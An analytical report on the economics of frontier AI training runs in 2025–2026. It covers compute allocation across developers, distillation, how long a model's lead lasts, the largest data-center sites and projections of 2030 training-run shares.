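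However, the number of users can overstate the benefit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it isn't clear whether people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine benefit directly from more intelligent models. OpenAI is trying to move its users toward tasks in which the model acts for them, such as booking tickets.

OpenAI is also trying to use one model for more products. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* describes plans for a single app that combines coding, chat and browsing. OpenAI has abandoned video generation, and Brockman told Stratechery that it cancelled its video generator, Sora, because a shortage of compute forced it to focus. Each product that runs on the main language model adds to the return on training that model, while a video model needs its own training run. OpenAI's choice shows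 that it expects concentrating its compute to pay off, but there isn't yet any public evidence that it has.

### Does the best model earn more?

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Astra costs 50% more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and Sol scores 162. Customers therefore pay considerably more for a modest lead on this index.

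Astra may need more compute per task than Sol, in which case part of the higher price would cover that compute. If it needs 50% more, OpenAI earns 50% more per task but the same amount per chip. A company short of chips would then gain nothing from the higher price unless the better model also attracted work that Sol couldn't do.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that falling behind is expensive. Its revenue grew 45% in three months, which thezvi considers disappointing for the company and links to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage (The Indian Express, 2026), so they could cut their spending quickly. But thezvi also mentions seasonal demand and problems with data retention, and Anthropic cut some prices that quarter, so it isn't clear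 how much the quality of its models mattered.

Even if the best model earns more, the largest run may not produce it. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat rivals' best models. GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people, and Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

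### A large model can teach smaller ones

A developer can also profit from a large model that few customers use directly, by training a smaller model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Ordinary training text contains only the token that actually came next, but a teacher can also give a probability for every token that might have come next, so the student learns more from the same text. Alternatively, the student can learn from the teacher's complete answers.

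Suppose a teacher costs $400 million to train and $10 per million tokens to run, while its student handles most requests nearly as well for $1 per million. If customers use 100 trillion tokens a year, serving them costs $1 billion with the teacher and $100 million with the student. The $900 million saved in the first year is more than twice what the teacher cost to train. These savings count as a return on training the teacher only if the developer couldn't have made an equally good small model without it.

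Distillation also uses compute. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, generating a token with the teacher takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student on it. Generating a tenth of the student's training text this way therefore adds a third to the compute needed to train the student.

There is good evidence that distillation works, such as Nvidia's and Microsoft's reasoning models, but little evidence of how much it earns the developer that paid to train the teacher model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model to make GPT-5 faster and cheaper to run, but doesn't claim that it did. Measuring the return on a large teacher would require comparing its students with models of the same size trained without it, and leading developers don't publish such comparisons.

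Rivals can also distill a model once it is on sale. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude cost far less than training a model like Claude. Distillation can therefore both increase what a large run earns for its owner and shorten the owner's lead.

### How long a lead lasts

PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months. If a better model earns an extra $1 billion in its first month and this monthly amount halves every six months, the total is about $9.2 billion. With a half-life of 12 months, it is about $17.8 billion. Halving the half-life therefore roughly halves both *k* and the best size for the run.

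The estimate is a judgment. PitchBook also says that the costs of switching models last longer than benchmark leads. A company that has built Claude into its software may keep paying for it after a rival scores higher. Revenue could therefore outlast the technical lead, which would make a large run more attractive.

Leads over rival models were short in September 2026. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month. By the end of October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. Cheaper models also limit what the leader can charge. Tom's Hardware describes DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as much less expensive and good enough for many customers.

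A lead can also shrink before the model comes out. Brockman said that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. If a lead's value halves every six months, it would fall by more than half during a seven-month wait. OpenAI's lead probably lost much less value in 2022, because the company had fewer serious competitors.

The model from the largest run is also unlikely to be best at everything. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A developer could instead divide its compute among several models for different customers. Under the 14% rule, splitting one run into ten equal ones would leave each model with 16% more removable error, which specialization would have to offset. A developer can avoid part of this loss by pre-training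 one large model and post-training it differently for each product.

### When a run fails or has to wait

Splitting compute across several runs reduces the risk of losing the whole investment. If a $400 million run has a 20% chance of producing nothing useful, the developer has a 20% chance of losing everything it spent. If it instead does four $100 million runs, each with the same chance of failure, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%, provided that the failures are independent. However, each smaller run produces a model with about 10% more removable error than the single large run would.

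But the failures often aren't independent. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft first. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the model as a new "frontier" base model, from which a company can develop others through further training. The delay affected the start of pre-training, so Anthropic probably didn't interrupt a run already in progress, despite NDTV's headline.

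Theft is an especially serious risk for a giant run because all its results are in one set of parameters. The parameters of the Qwen3 model in the reinforcement-learning experiment took up about 235 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Someone who copies such a file gets the benefit of the whole run without paying for it, and the developer could lose its lead at once.

Anthropic hasn't said how many chips it had reserved for the run or what it did with them during the delay. Leaving 100,000 H100-equivalents idle for 30 days would have cost $144 million at $2 an hour each, but Anthropic was short of compute and had good reason to use its chips for other work. Releasing the model later could cost more than idle chips. If rivals keep improving and the model's lead over them has a half-life of six to 12 months, a one-month delay loses 6% to 11% of the lead's value. NDTV reports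 that Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Smaller runs might not have avoided the delay. If Anthropic considered its security too weak for one advanced model, it would probably have decided the same about four similar models on the same systems. OpenAI's delay of its largest reinforcement-learning run also followed a problem that affected other work. Splitting the compute into smaller runs helps more against technical failures, such as a bad training recipe or an unstable run, than against weak security across the company.

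A developer may also sell only part of what a finished model can do. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program that proves a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for selected users, but until then, most customers can't pay for one of the model's strongest abilities.

### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less compute

GPT-5's smaller training run broke sharply with OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about 100-fold with each generation. Epoch AI attributes the change to reinforcement learning having a much higher marginal return than pre-training.

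In its illustration, OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million. A dollar of post-training therefore bought at least 100 times as much improvement. (A footnote gives a higher figure: Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.)

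This advantage shrinks as a developer spends more on post-training. Once post-training costs $20 million, tripling it takes another $40 million, and the advantage falls to tenfold. At $200 million, there is no advantage left. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

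The high return explains why OpenAI spent more on post-training, but not why it used a smaller base model. OpenAI had already pre-trained GPT-4.5 and could have applied the new methods to it. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long or used too much compute. Rollouts and experiments use more compute with a larger model, and OpenAI also needed time to collect good training problems.

OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models had been ahead in coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build that model. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger GPT-5, but it was under intense pressure to release something better. Waiting would have made the new model less valuable, and the chip shortage made OpenAI's other uses for its chips more valuable.

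Epoch AI inferred this explanation from outside OpenAI, which hasn't confirmed it. The estimate that the new methods could replace 90% of pre-training also comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, gave a similar explanation for the pause in larger runs. He wrote that pre-training wasn't dead but was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

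OpenAI made GPT-5's final training run smaller than GPT-4.5's but didn't save compute overall. Its spending on R&D compute rose in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI would have many more chips by then. It said this forecast could be wrong if there was a shortage of good training text or reinforcement learning environments.

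### What GPT-6 Astra used

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute or, as Artificial Analysis notes, its parameter count. When Stratechery asked whether Astra had a new pre-training run, Brockman declined to discuss such details, but he said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying the chips were Grace Blackwell. The article's text describes his figure as 100,000 racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs, with about ten times the computing power of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Huang must have meant 100,000 GPUs, which also agrees with Brockman's figure.

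The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives 90 to 120 days and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, but doesn't explain where these figures come from. The unofficial page *GPT 6* lists pre-training from about January to about July 2026, or roughly 180 days. The table shows what each length implies, assuming 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and the 41% utilization of Meta's Llama run.

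| Length of the run | Cost at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $540 million to $760 million | 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 120 days | $720 million to $1.0 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The same method gave about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, so Astra would have used three to six times as much. Reinforcement learning could make the true figure much lower. Over 90 days, Astra would have used less compute than GPT-4.5 if its average utilization was below 14%, which is possible for a run that consisted mostly of rollouts. But according to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run. Unless the company was referring only to the number of chips, Epoch AI's forecast was correct.

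In another forecast, reported by Transformer, Josh You predicted that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra isn't clearly a counterexample, because the estimates in the table include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

Astra's run was probably larger than GPT-4.5's, but it took a smaller share of OpenAI's spending. Infobae's range for the cost of the run, $500 million to $1 billion, is 1% to 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At OpenAI's average price for 2025, about $2 per hour for computing power equal to one H100, a 90- to 120-day run would cost $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, or 2% to 3% of the planned spending. GPT-4.5's run took about 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending. OpenAI's fleet had grown so much that the company could do a larger run while taking a smaller share of its compute away from other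 work.

### Conditions for a giant run

The formula for the best size shows how much each condition matters. If a run might fail, its expected value is *k* times its chance of success. The values below are invented.

| Situation | *k* | Chance of success | What a dollar earns elsewhere | Best cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | 100% | $2 | $2.2 billion |
| Customers are waiting for compute | $10 billion | 100% | $5 | $0.9 billion |
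| Rivals catch up twice as fast | $5 billion | 100% | $2 | $1.1 billion |
| The run may fail or stay unreleased | $10 billion | 80% | $2 | $1.7 billion |
| Smaller models learn from it and double its value | $20 billion | 100% | $2 | $4.3 billion |

A shortage of chips reduces the best size for a training run more than a one-in-five chance of failure does. A giant run therefore makes the most sense just after a developer has added a lot of computers and before customers are using them all. The case is also stronger when the developer has already tested its recipe and made the cheaper improvements from post-training. OpenAI was in the opposite position in early 2025, when it had too few chips and a new method still offered large gains for little money.

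A developer behind the leaders has less reason to attempt a giant run. Customers who want the best model will go elsewhere unless the run produces it, and those who want a cheap model may be satisfied with one distilled from a competitor's. In 2025, xAI had enough chips for a very large run, but it had far fewer paying customers than OpenAI to spread the cost across.

The next run could be much larger than Astra's. Huang expects 400,000 GPUs for the next model, according to Infobae, though he didn't say when the run would start or how long it would last. At Astra's estimated length and hourly price, using all of them would cost $2.2 billion to $4.0 billion. If a dollar earns $2 elsewhere, the run makes sense only if ten times as much compute would add at least $10 billion to $19 billion to the model's lifetime earnings after serving costs. If OpenAI is so short of chips that a dollar earns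 $5 with customers, the required gain rises to between $25 billion and $46 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, so the larger run makes sense only if the market keeps growing quickly.

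## Could a $100-billion budget buy a $100-billion training cluster?

A $100 billion budget could buy a $100 billion training cluster if the buyer spent it all on one cluster, but large developers have too many other uses for their chips to do that. If a company divided $100 billion of capex the way Google does, about $5.5 billion would go to the computers used for its largest training run. At a laboratory like OpenAI, which has no older business that needs chips, the figure would be about $20 billion. A developer could still assemble a $100 billion cluster over several years, but it would have to pay for most of it through the cluster's other work.

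### How Google divides its AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI notes that Google expected the share to be "just over half" in 2026.

That doesn't mean Google DeepMind gets the other half. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The internal half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with older products such as search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI therefore estimated DeepMind's part of each half separately:

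50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

The 90% interval is 32% to 67%, and Epoch AI says the 35% and the 57% required "significant guesswork". It reasoned that business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in Google Cloud, because Anthropic seemed to sell more to businesses than Google did and used less than 1 million H100-equivalents for all its inference.

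The main evidence for the internal half is an accounting line called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, almost 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending that year. Google pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent them, so DeepMind could plausibly have had about a million H100-equivalents for R&D alone.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of Google's compute. If half went to Google Cloud, that would leave only 10% for search, advertising, consumer Gemini and everything else, which seems too little. Ashkenazi's "half" is also ambiguous, because Google didn't say whether it meant dollars, electrical power or computing capacity.

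### How Meta divides its AI chips

Meta's recommendation systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. They are large AI models and need chips for both training and inference. In mid-2025, industry analysts estimated in passing on a podcast that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI laboratory.

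Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate a median of 52% for the laboratory at the end of 2025, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls the estimate "pretty rough". Meta began a hiring spree for the laboratory in 2025 and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute", so the podcast figure may be out of date.

Meta also said early in 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business. This only weakly limits the laboratory's share of AI spending, because core business includes ordinary servers and buildings. Suppose 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business. The 30% unrelated to AI would all count as core business, leaving 21% of capex for recommendation systems. Those systems would take 30% of Meta's AI spending, and the laboratory could have the other 70%.

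### Following the $100 billion

Dean estimated that AI servers made up 42% of Google's capex in 2024. At that share, a $100 billion budget would include $42 billion of AI servers. If servers account for 70% of an AI data center's cost, as in the industry estimate of $35 billion out of $50 billion, then buildings, power supply and cooling would add another $18 billion, bringing the AI total to about $60 billion.

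OpenAI has little capital spending of its own. In its case, cloud companies spend the $100 billion, and all of it goes to data centers for OpenAI.

The next factor is the share of compute that goes to R&D rather than serving. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, and the table assumes the same for DeepMind because Google doesn't publish a figure. The last factor is the largest run's share of R&D compute, which is based on GPT-4.5. That run used about 30% of OpenAI's fleet when R&D took 74% of compute spending, so it used about 40% of the chips available for R&D.

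| Part of the money | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| AI servers with their buildings and power | 60%, or $60 billion | 100%, or $100 billion |
| Reaches the AI laboratory | 46%, or $27.6 billion | 100%, or $100 billion |
| Used for R&D | 50%, or $13.8 billion | 50%, or $50 billion |
| On the largest run while it lasts | 40%, or $5.5 billion | 40%, or $20 billion |

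With Meta's shares, the result is about $7.4 billion.

These amounts all include buildings and power. Without buildings and power, Google's largest run accounts for $3.9 billion of the $42 billion for AI servers, which is the same 9.2%. Dividing the $3.9 billion by $60 billion would understate the share at 6.4%, because only the $60 billion includes buildings.

GPT-4.5's share of the R&D chips could have been anywhere from 22% to 76%, which puts OpenAI's result between $11 billion and $38 billion. Combining the same range with the interval for DeepMind's share puts Google's result between $2 billion and $15 billion. The 60% figure for AI's share of Google's capex is also two years old, and that share has probably grown since. At 80%, Google's central result would be $7.4 billion.

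The calculation also assumes that a developer divides new chips the same way as its existing fleet. Developers prefer their newest chips for the largest run, so that run's share of one year's purchases could be higher. If the share were twice as high, the results would be $11 billion and $40 billion.

OpenAI's latest large run suggests a lower share. The 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra had about 14% of the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or 29% of the half used for R&D. At 14% of the fleet, a $100-billion budget would buy about $14 billion of computers for the largest run.

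For Alphabet, $100 billion is about six months of capital spending. The company spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion as cash flow stays deep red* (2026). It expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the whole year and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). At 5.5% of a $200 billion budget, the computers used for Google's largest run would cost $11 billion.

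### The largest sites in late 2026

No single site comes close to costing $100 billion yet. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. IT power in the table is the electrical capacity for the computers, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner and main user | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
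|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 | About $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 | About $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, probably for OpenAI and itself | 636 megawatts | 769,000 | $24.1 billion |

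The costs of New Carlisle, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *AI data centers updates* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. All three work out to $38 billion per gigawatt, so Epoch AI apparently applied one rate to every site. The other two costs in the table use the same rate. That rate may be too high for New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own chips instead of Nvidia's.

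SpaceX's accounts suggest that the rate is about right for Nvidia chips. By April 2026, Colossus 2 had cost $18.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the hardware at Colossus 1 had cost over $7 billion, for a total of about $26 billion. SpaceX's capital spending on AI from the start of 2024 to March 2026 was also about $26 billion, though some of it may have paid for chips that arrived later.

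A site's cost is an upper limit on the cost of a cluster there, and the actual cluster may be much smaller. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Several companies may also share a site. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use parts of Colossus 2, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. If those GPUs are Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, they make up about 19% of the site's computing power.

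A single training run may occasionally use a whole site. According to Epoch AI, Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 to at least March 2026. That equals the capacity of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, so OpenAI may have started training Astra on everything then running there. At Epoch AI's rate, that capacity cost about $8 billion, or about one-twelfth of the cost of a $100 billion cluster.

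Construction speed is another limit. SpaceX brought roughly $47 billion of capacity online at Colossus 2 in little more than a year, starting in October 2025. Spending $100 billion at one site within a year would require building about twice as fast.

### Power at one campus

At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion site needs about 2.6 gigawatts for its computers. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 50%, for a total of 3.2 to 4 gigawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

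The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would cost less than $100 billion. According to *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, it should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle second, with 1,925 megawatts planned for the same year. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Fairwater Wisconsin were 1.4 times as large as expected, it would cost $120 billion.

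Plans for sites this large change often. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that Fairwater Wisconsin's four buildings would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. Microsoft has since switched to a design with 11 buildings. The new estimate is that the site will use about 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts, including cooling, and reach that level at least four months later than first projected.

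Recent growth makes a $100 billion site plausible soon. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues from Colossus 2's current size, the record will reach 2.6 gigawatts in about October 2027. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every 13 months, a pace that would reach 2.6 gigawatts in early 2028. None of the planned sites that Epoch AI tracks is that large, so either trend would require a site it hasn't found or an expansion of the plans for a site it already tracks.

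Developers can get around slow grid connections, at least for a while. SpaceX powers Colossus 2 partly with gas turbines that it installed across the state border in Mississippi.

### Chips of different generations

A site built over several years will contain several kinds of chips. Fairwater Wisconsin's first two buildings should hold 889,000 H100-equivalents for $27.9 billion, or about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. The other nine buildings, due in 2028, would add 3.6 million for $57.8 billion, or about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. The first two buildings would then provide a fifth of the site's computing power but account for a third of its cost.

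Mixing old and new chips in one pre-training run is awkward because the chips have to combine their results every few seconds. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are twice as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the new ones spend half their time waiting and the cluster runs at two-thirds of its potential speed. Giving the new chips twice as much work fixes this in principle, but the chips also differ in memory and network speed, so engineers have to divide the model differently for each kind.

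Chips from different makers are even harder to combine, because they need different software. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Amazon's Trainium2 chips provided about 46% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. A training run confined to Trainium2 couldn't have used more than that share, even if Anthropic had stopped all other work on those chips.

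### Fleets scattered across many sites

Most of a large developer's chips are far from its biggest site. The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of each developer's chip fleet at the end of 2025 with the largest site in Epoch AI's data that the developer was using then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in the fleet | Largest site | Site as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 615,000 | Colossus 2, with 278,000 | 45% |
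| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, with 471,000 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, with about 370,000 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, with about 210,000 | 13% |

OpenAI's figure is a maximum because the company shares Fairwater Atlanta with others. On the other hand, Epoch AI's survey covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so some developers may have had larger sites that it missed. Meta isn't in the table because Prometheus grew more than fourfold between October 2025 and January 2026, which makes its size at the end of 2025 uncertain.

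If a training run has to stay at one site, these percentages are the largest share of a developer's fleet that it could use. None of the four developers could have given such a run 80% of its capacity, the share that some forecasts give.

### Training across sites

Developers can get around this limit by connecting their sites, as Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to do. Herrera (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Atlanta site would have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs and dedicated high-speed connections to other Fairwater locations. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* also describes this move toward interconnected sites. Google had already reported in 2023 that it trained its Gemini Ultra model on chips in several data centers.

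Usually, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the parameters and apply the average. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending that within ten seconds requires a connection of 1.6 terabits per second. This is over 200 times the bandwidth the Qwen3 experiment would have needed to send its parameters to a distant group of chips generating rollouts. Compressing the changes or exchanging them less often reduces the bandwidth needed, but can make training less effective.

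The distance between sites matters less. Atlanta and the Wisconsin site are about 1,100 kilometers apart, and light takes between five and six milliseconds to travel that far through optical fiber. That delay is short if the sites exchange results every few seconds, but it would be far too long if the developer split each layer of the model between them, because the chips would then have to communicate many times within each training step.

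More sites also mean more text per training step, since each copy of the model needs enough text to keep its chips busy. Beyond a certain amount, extra text makes each step only slightly more useful, so doubling the number of sites doesn't double how fast the model learns.

By mid-2028, Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta should together have cost about $110 billion. If the connections between them are fast enough, they could in principle work as a $100 billion training cluster. But Microsoft would have to reserve both for one run. According to Herrera, OpenAI is one of Fairwater's largest customers, but xAI and the French developer Mistral AI will also use the Atlanta site, and Microsoft will train its own models there. None of these companies has published how much of a large run it has spread across the two sites.

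### Several years of purchases

The best reason to think a $100 billion cluster will exist is that chips last for several years, so a developer can combine hardware bought with several annual budgets. If cloud companies spent $100 billion a year on OpenAI's computers for five years, OpenAI would have hardware and buildings that cost $500 billion. A training run on 20% of that, the share used in the calculation above, would use a $100 billion cluster. With Google's percentages instead, the same five years of spending would give a cluster of about $28 billion.

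When budgets are growing, computers bought in earlier years add less relative to the latest year's purchases. If spending rises 70% a year, as capex at the largest cloud companies has, five years of purchases cost only 2.3 times as much as the final year's. A developer whose latest budget was $100 billion would then have $45 billion of computers on its largest run if it used the same proportions as OpenAI, or $12 billion if it used Google's.

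A $100 billion cluster with a five-year life costs $20 billion a year. A 100-day training run would account for only $5.5 billion of that, so the cluster's work during the other 265 days has to cover the remaining $14.5 billion.

A fast-growing developer can even do a large run without diverting chips already in use. If its fleet quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, it grows by 41% every three months, so the chips that arrive in one quarter make up 29% of the fleet at the quarter's end. The developer can train on those chips for three months and then use them to serve customers, who get the extra capacity three months late. If the fleet only doubles each year, a quarter's new chips make up 16%.

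This depends on companies continuing to buy. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter was negative $9.1 billion, Gerut reported. Companies can borrow the difference, and Epoch AI doesn't expect financing to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

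### Can a training cluster switch to serving customers?

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 for inference less than two years after the site's first chips started work, which shows that a training cluster can also be used for inference. xAI had too few customers to use the site's full capacity itself. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Grok's features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT.

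High rental prices in 2026 also made switching attractive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. If they are Blackwell chips, that is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than twice what OpenAI paid on average in 2025.

But a cluster that is easy to rent out is also expensive to keep for training. At Colossus 2's cost in August 2026, $100 billion would buy about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Renting them out for 100 days would bring in $15 billion at $2 an hour and $34 billion at Google's price. A developer that trains on them for those 100 days gives up that income, even though the run's amortized cost is only $5.5 billion. (The higher figure is probably unrealistic, because so many chips would be a large addition to the world's supply and would push prices down.)

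Some of the money spent on a training cluster also goes to equipment that is of little use for serving, such as the network between servers, which accounts for 17% of the spending according to Cottier and colleagues. Serving a customer takes only a small group of chips, so a developer that planned to use the cluster mainly for serving could have bought a cheaper network.

Moving chips from serving to training is harder. Serving chips may be old, spread over many sites, or lack the fast network that pre-training needs, although they can still generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Developers may also have no right to use them for training, for example when a cloud company is using them to serve a developer's model to the cloud company's customers.

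Google and Meta own their chips but face similar limits. Google can't take back capacity it has promised to Anthropic and other cloud customers. Meta could reassign the chips behind its recommendation systems, but those systems support an advertising business with more than $200 billion in yearly revenue. Meta would have to expect a very large return from one model to risk much of that revenue for a three-month run.

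## What share do projections of 2030 training runs assume?

In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run of 2030 could use 26% of the power available to AI data centers in the United States. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. The figures differ partly because the 26% describes what a developer might manage in 2030 and counts only American capacity. But the 26% also leaves no compute for experiments. If the 2030 run instead took a share of its developer's compute similar to those OpenAI's large runs seem to have taken, it would be about three to six times smaller than forecast, unless power supply grows faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024.

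### How Epoch AI arrived at 26%

The 26% is the product of two assumptions, that the largest company has 33% of AI capacity and that it puts 80% of its capacity on one run. Epoch AI based the 33% on chip counts because it found more data on chips than on power. It estimated that the world had 1.5 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024, and that Google, the largest owner, had 400,000 to 1.4 million. The geometric means of these ranges are about 2.3 million and 750,000, which makes Google's share about a third. Google's range is wide because the company doesn't publish how many of its own chips it makes. Its newest generation came in a fast version and an efficient one, and Epoch AI assumed that the fast version made up between 10% and 90% of those chips.

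The 80% comes from the argument for an equal split between training and serving. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train its 2029 models and, in the following year, 1 unit to serve them. If its training compute grows fourfold a year, it uses 4 units in 2030 to train new models:

training's share = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

With threefold growth, training's share would be 75%, and with no growth it would be 50%. (Epoch AI's explanation has three-quarters of the compute going to training before it concludes that the share is 80%. Three-quarters would be right if total compute came to 4 units, and it would lower the 26% only to 25%.)

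Epoch AI's range of 16% to 40% comes from varying Google's share of the chips between 20% and 50%. Epoch AI kept the share of Google's chips used for the training run fixed at 80%, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about how Google would divide its compute.

That division is the weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI split compute between serving old models and training new ones, then assigned all the training compute to a single run, leaving none for experiments, synthetic data, smaller models or unreleased models. It later found that final runs took a small share of R&D compute spending at all three developers it studied.

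Epoch AI had reason to expect some concentration, since a company can use most of its capacity for training when a large run starts and use the same chips for inference later. It acknowledged that some companies might instead reserve a substantial part for inference. The allocations it collected for *AI in 2030* suggest that they do, with 60% to 80% of compute going to inference and only 20% to 40% to training.

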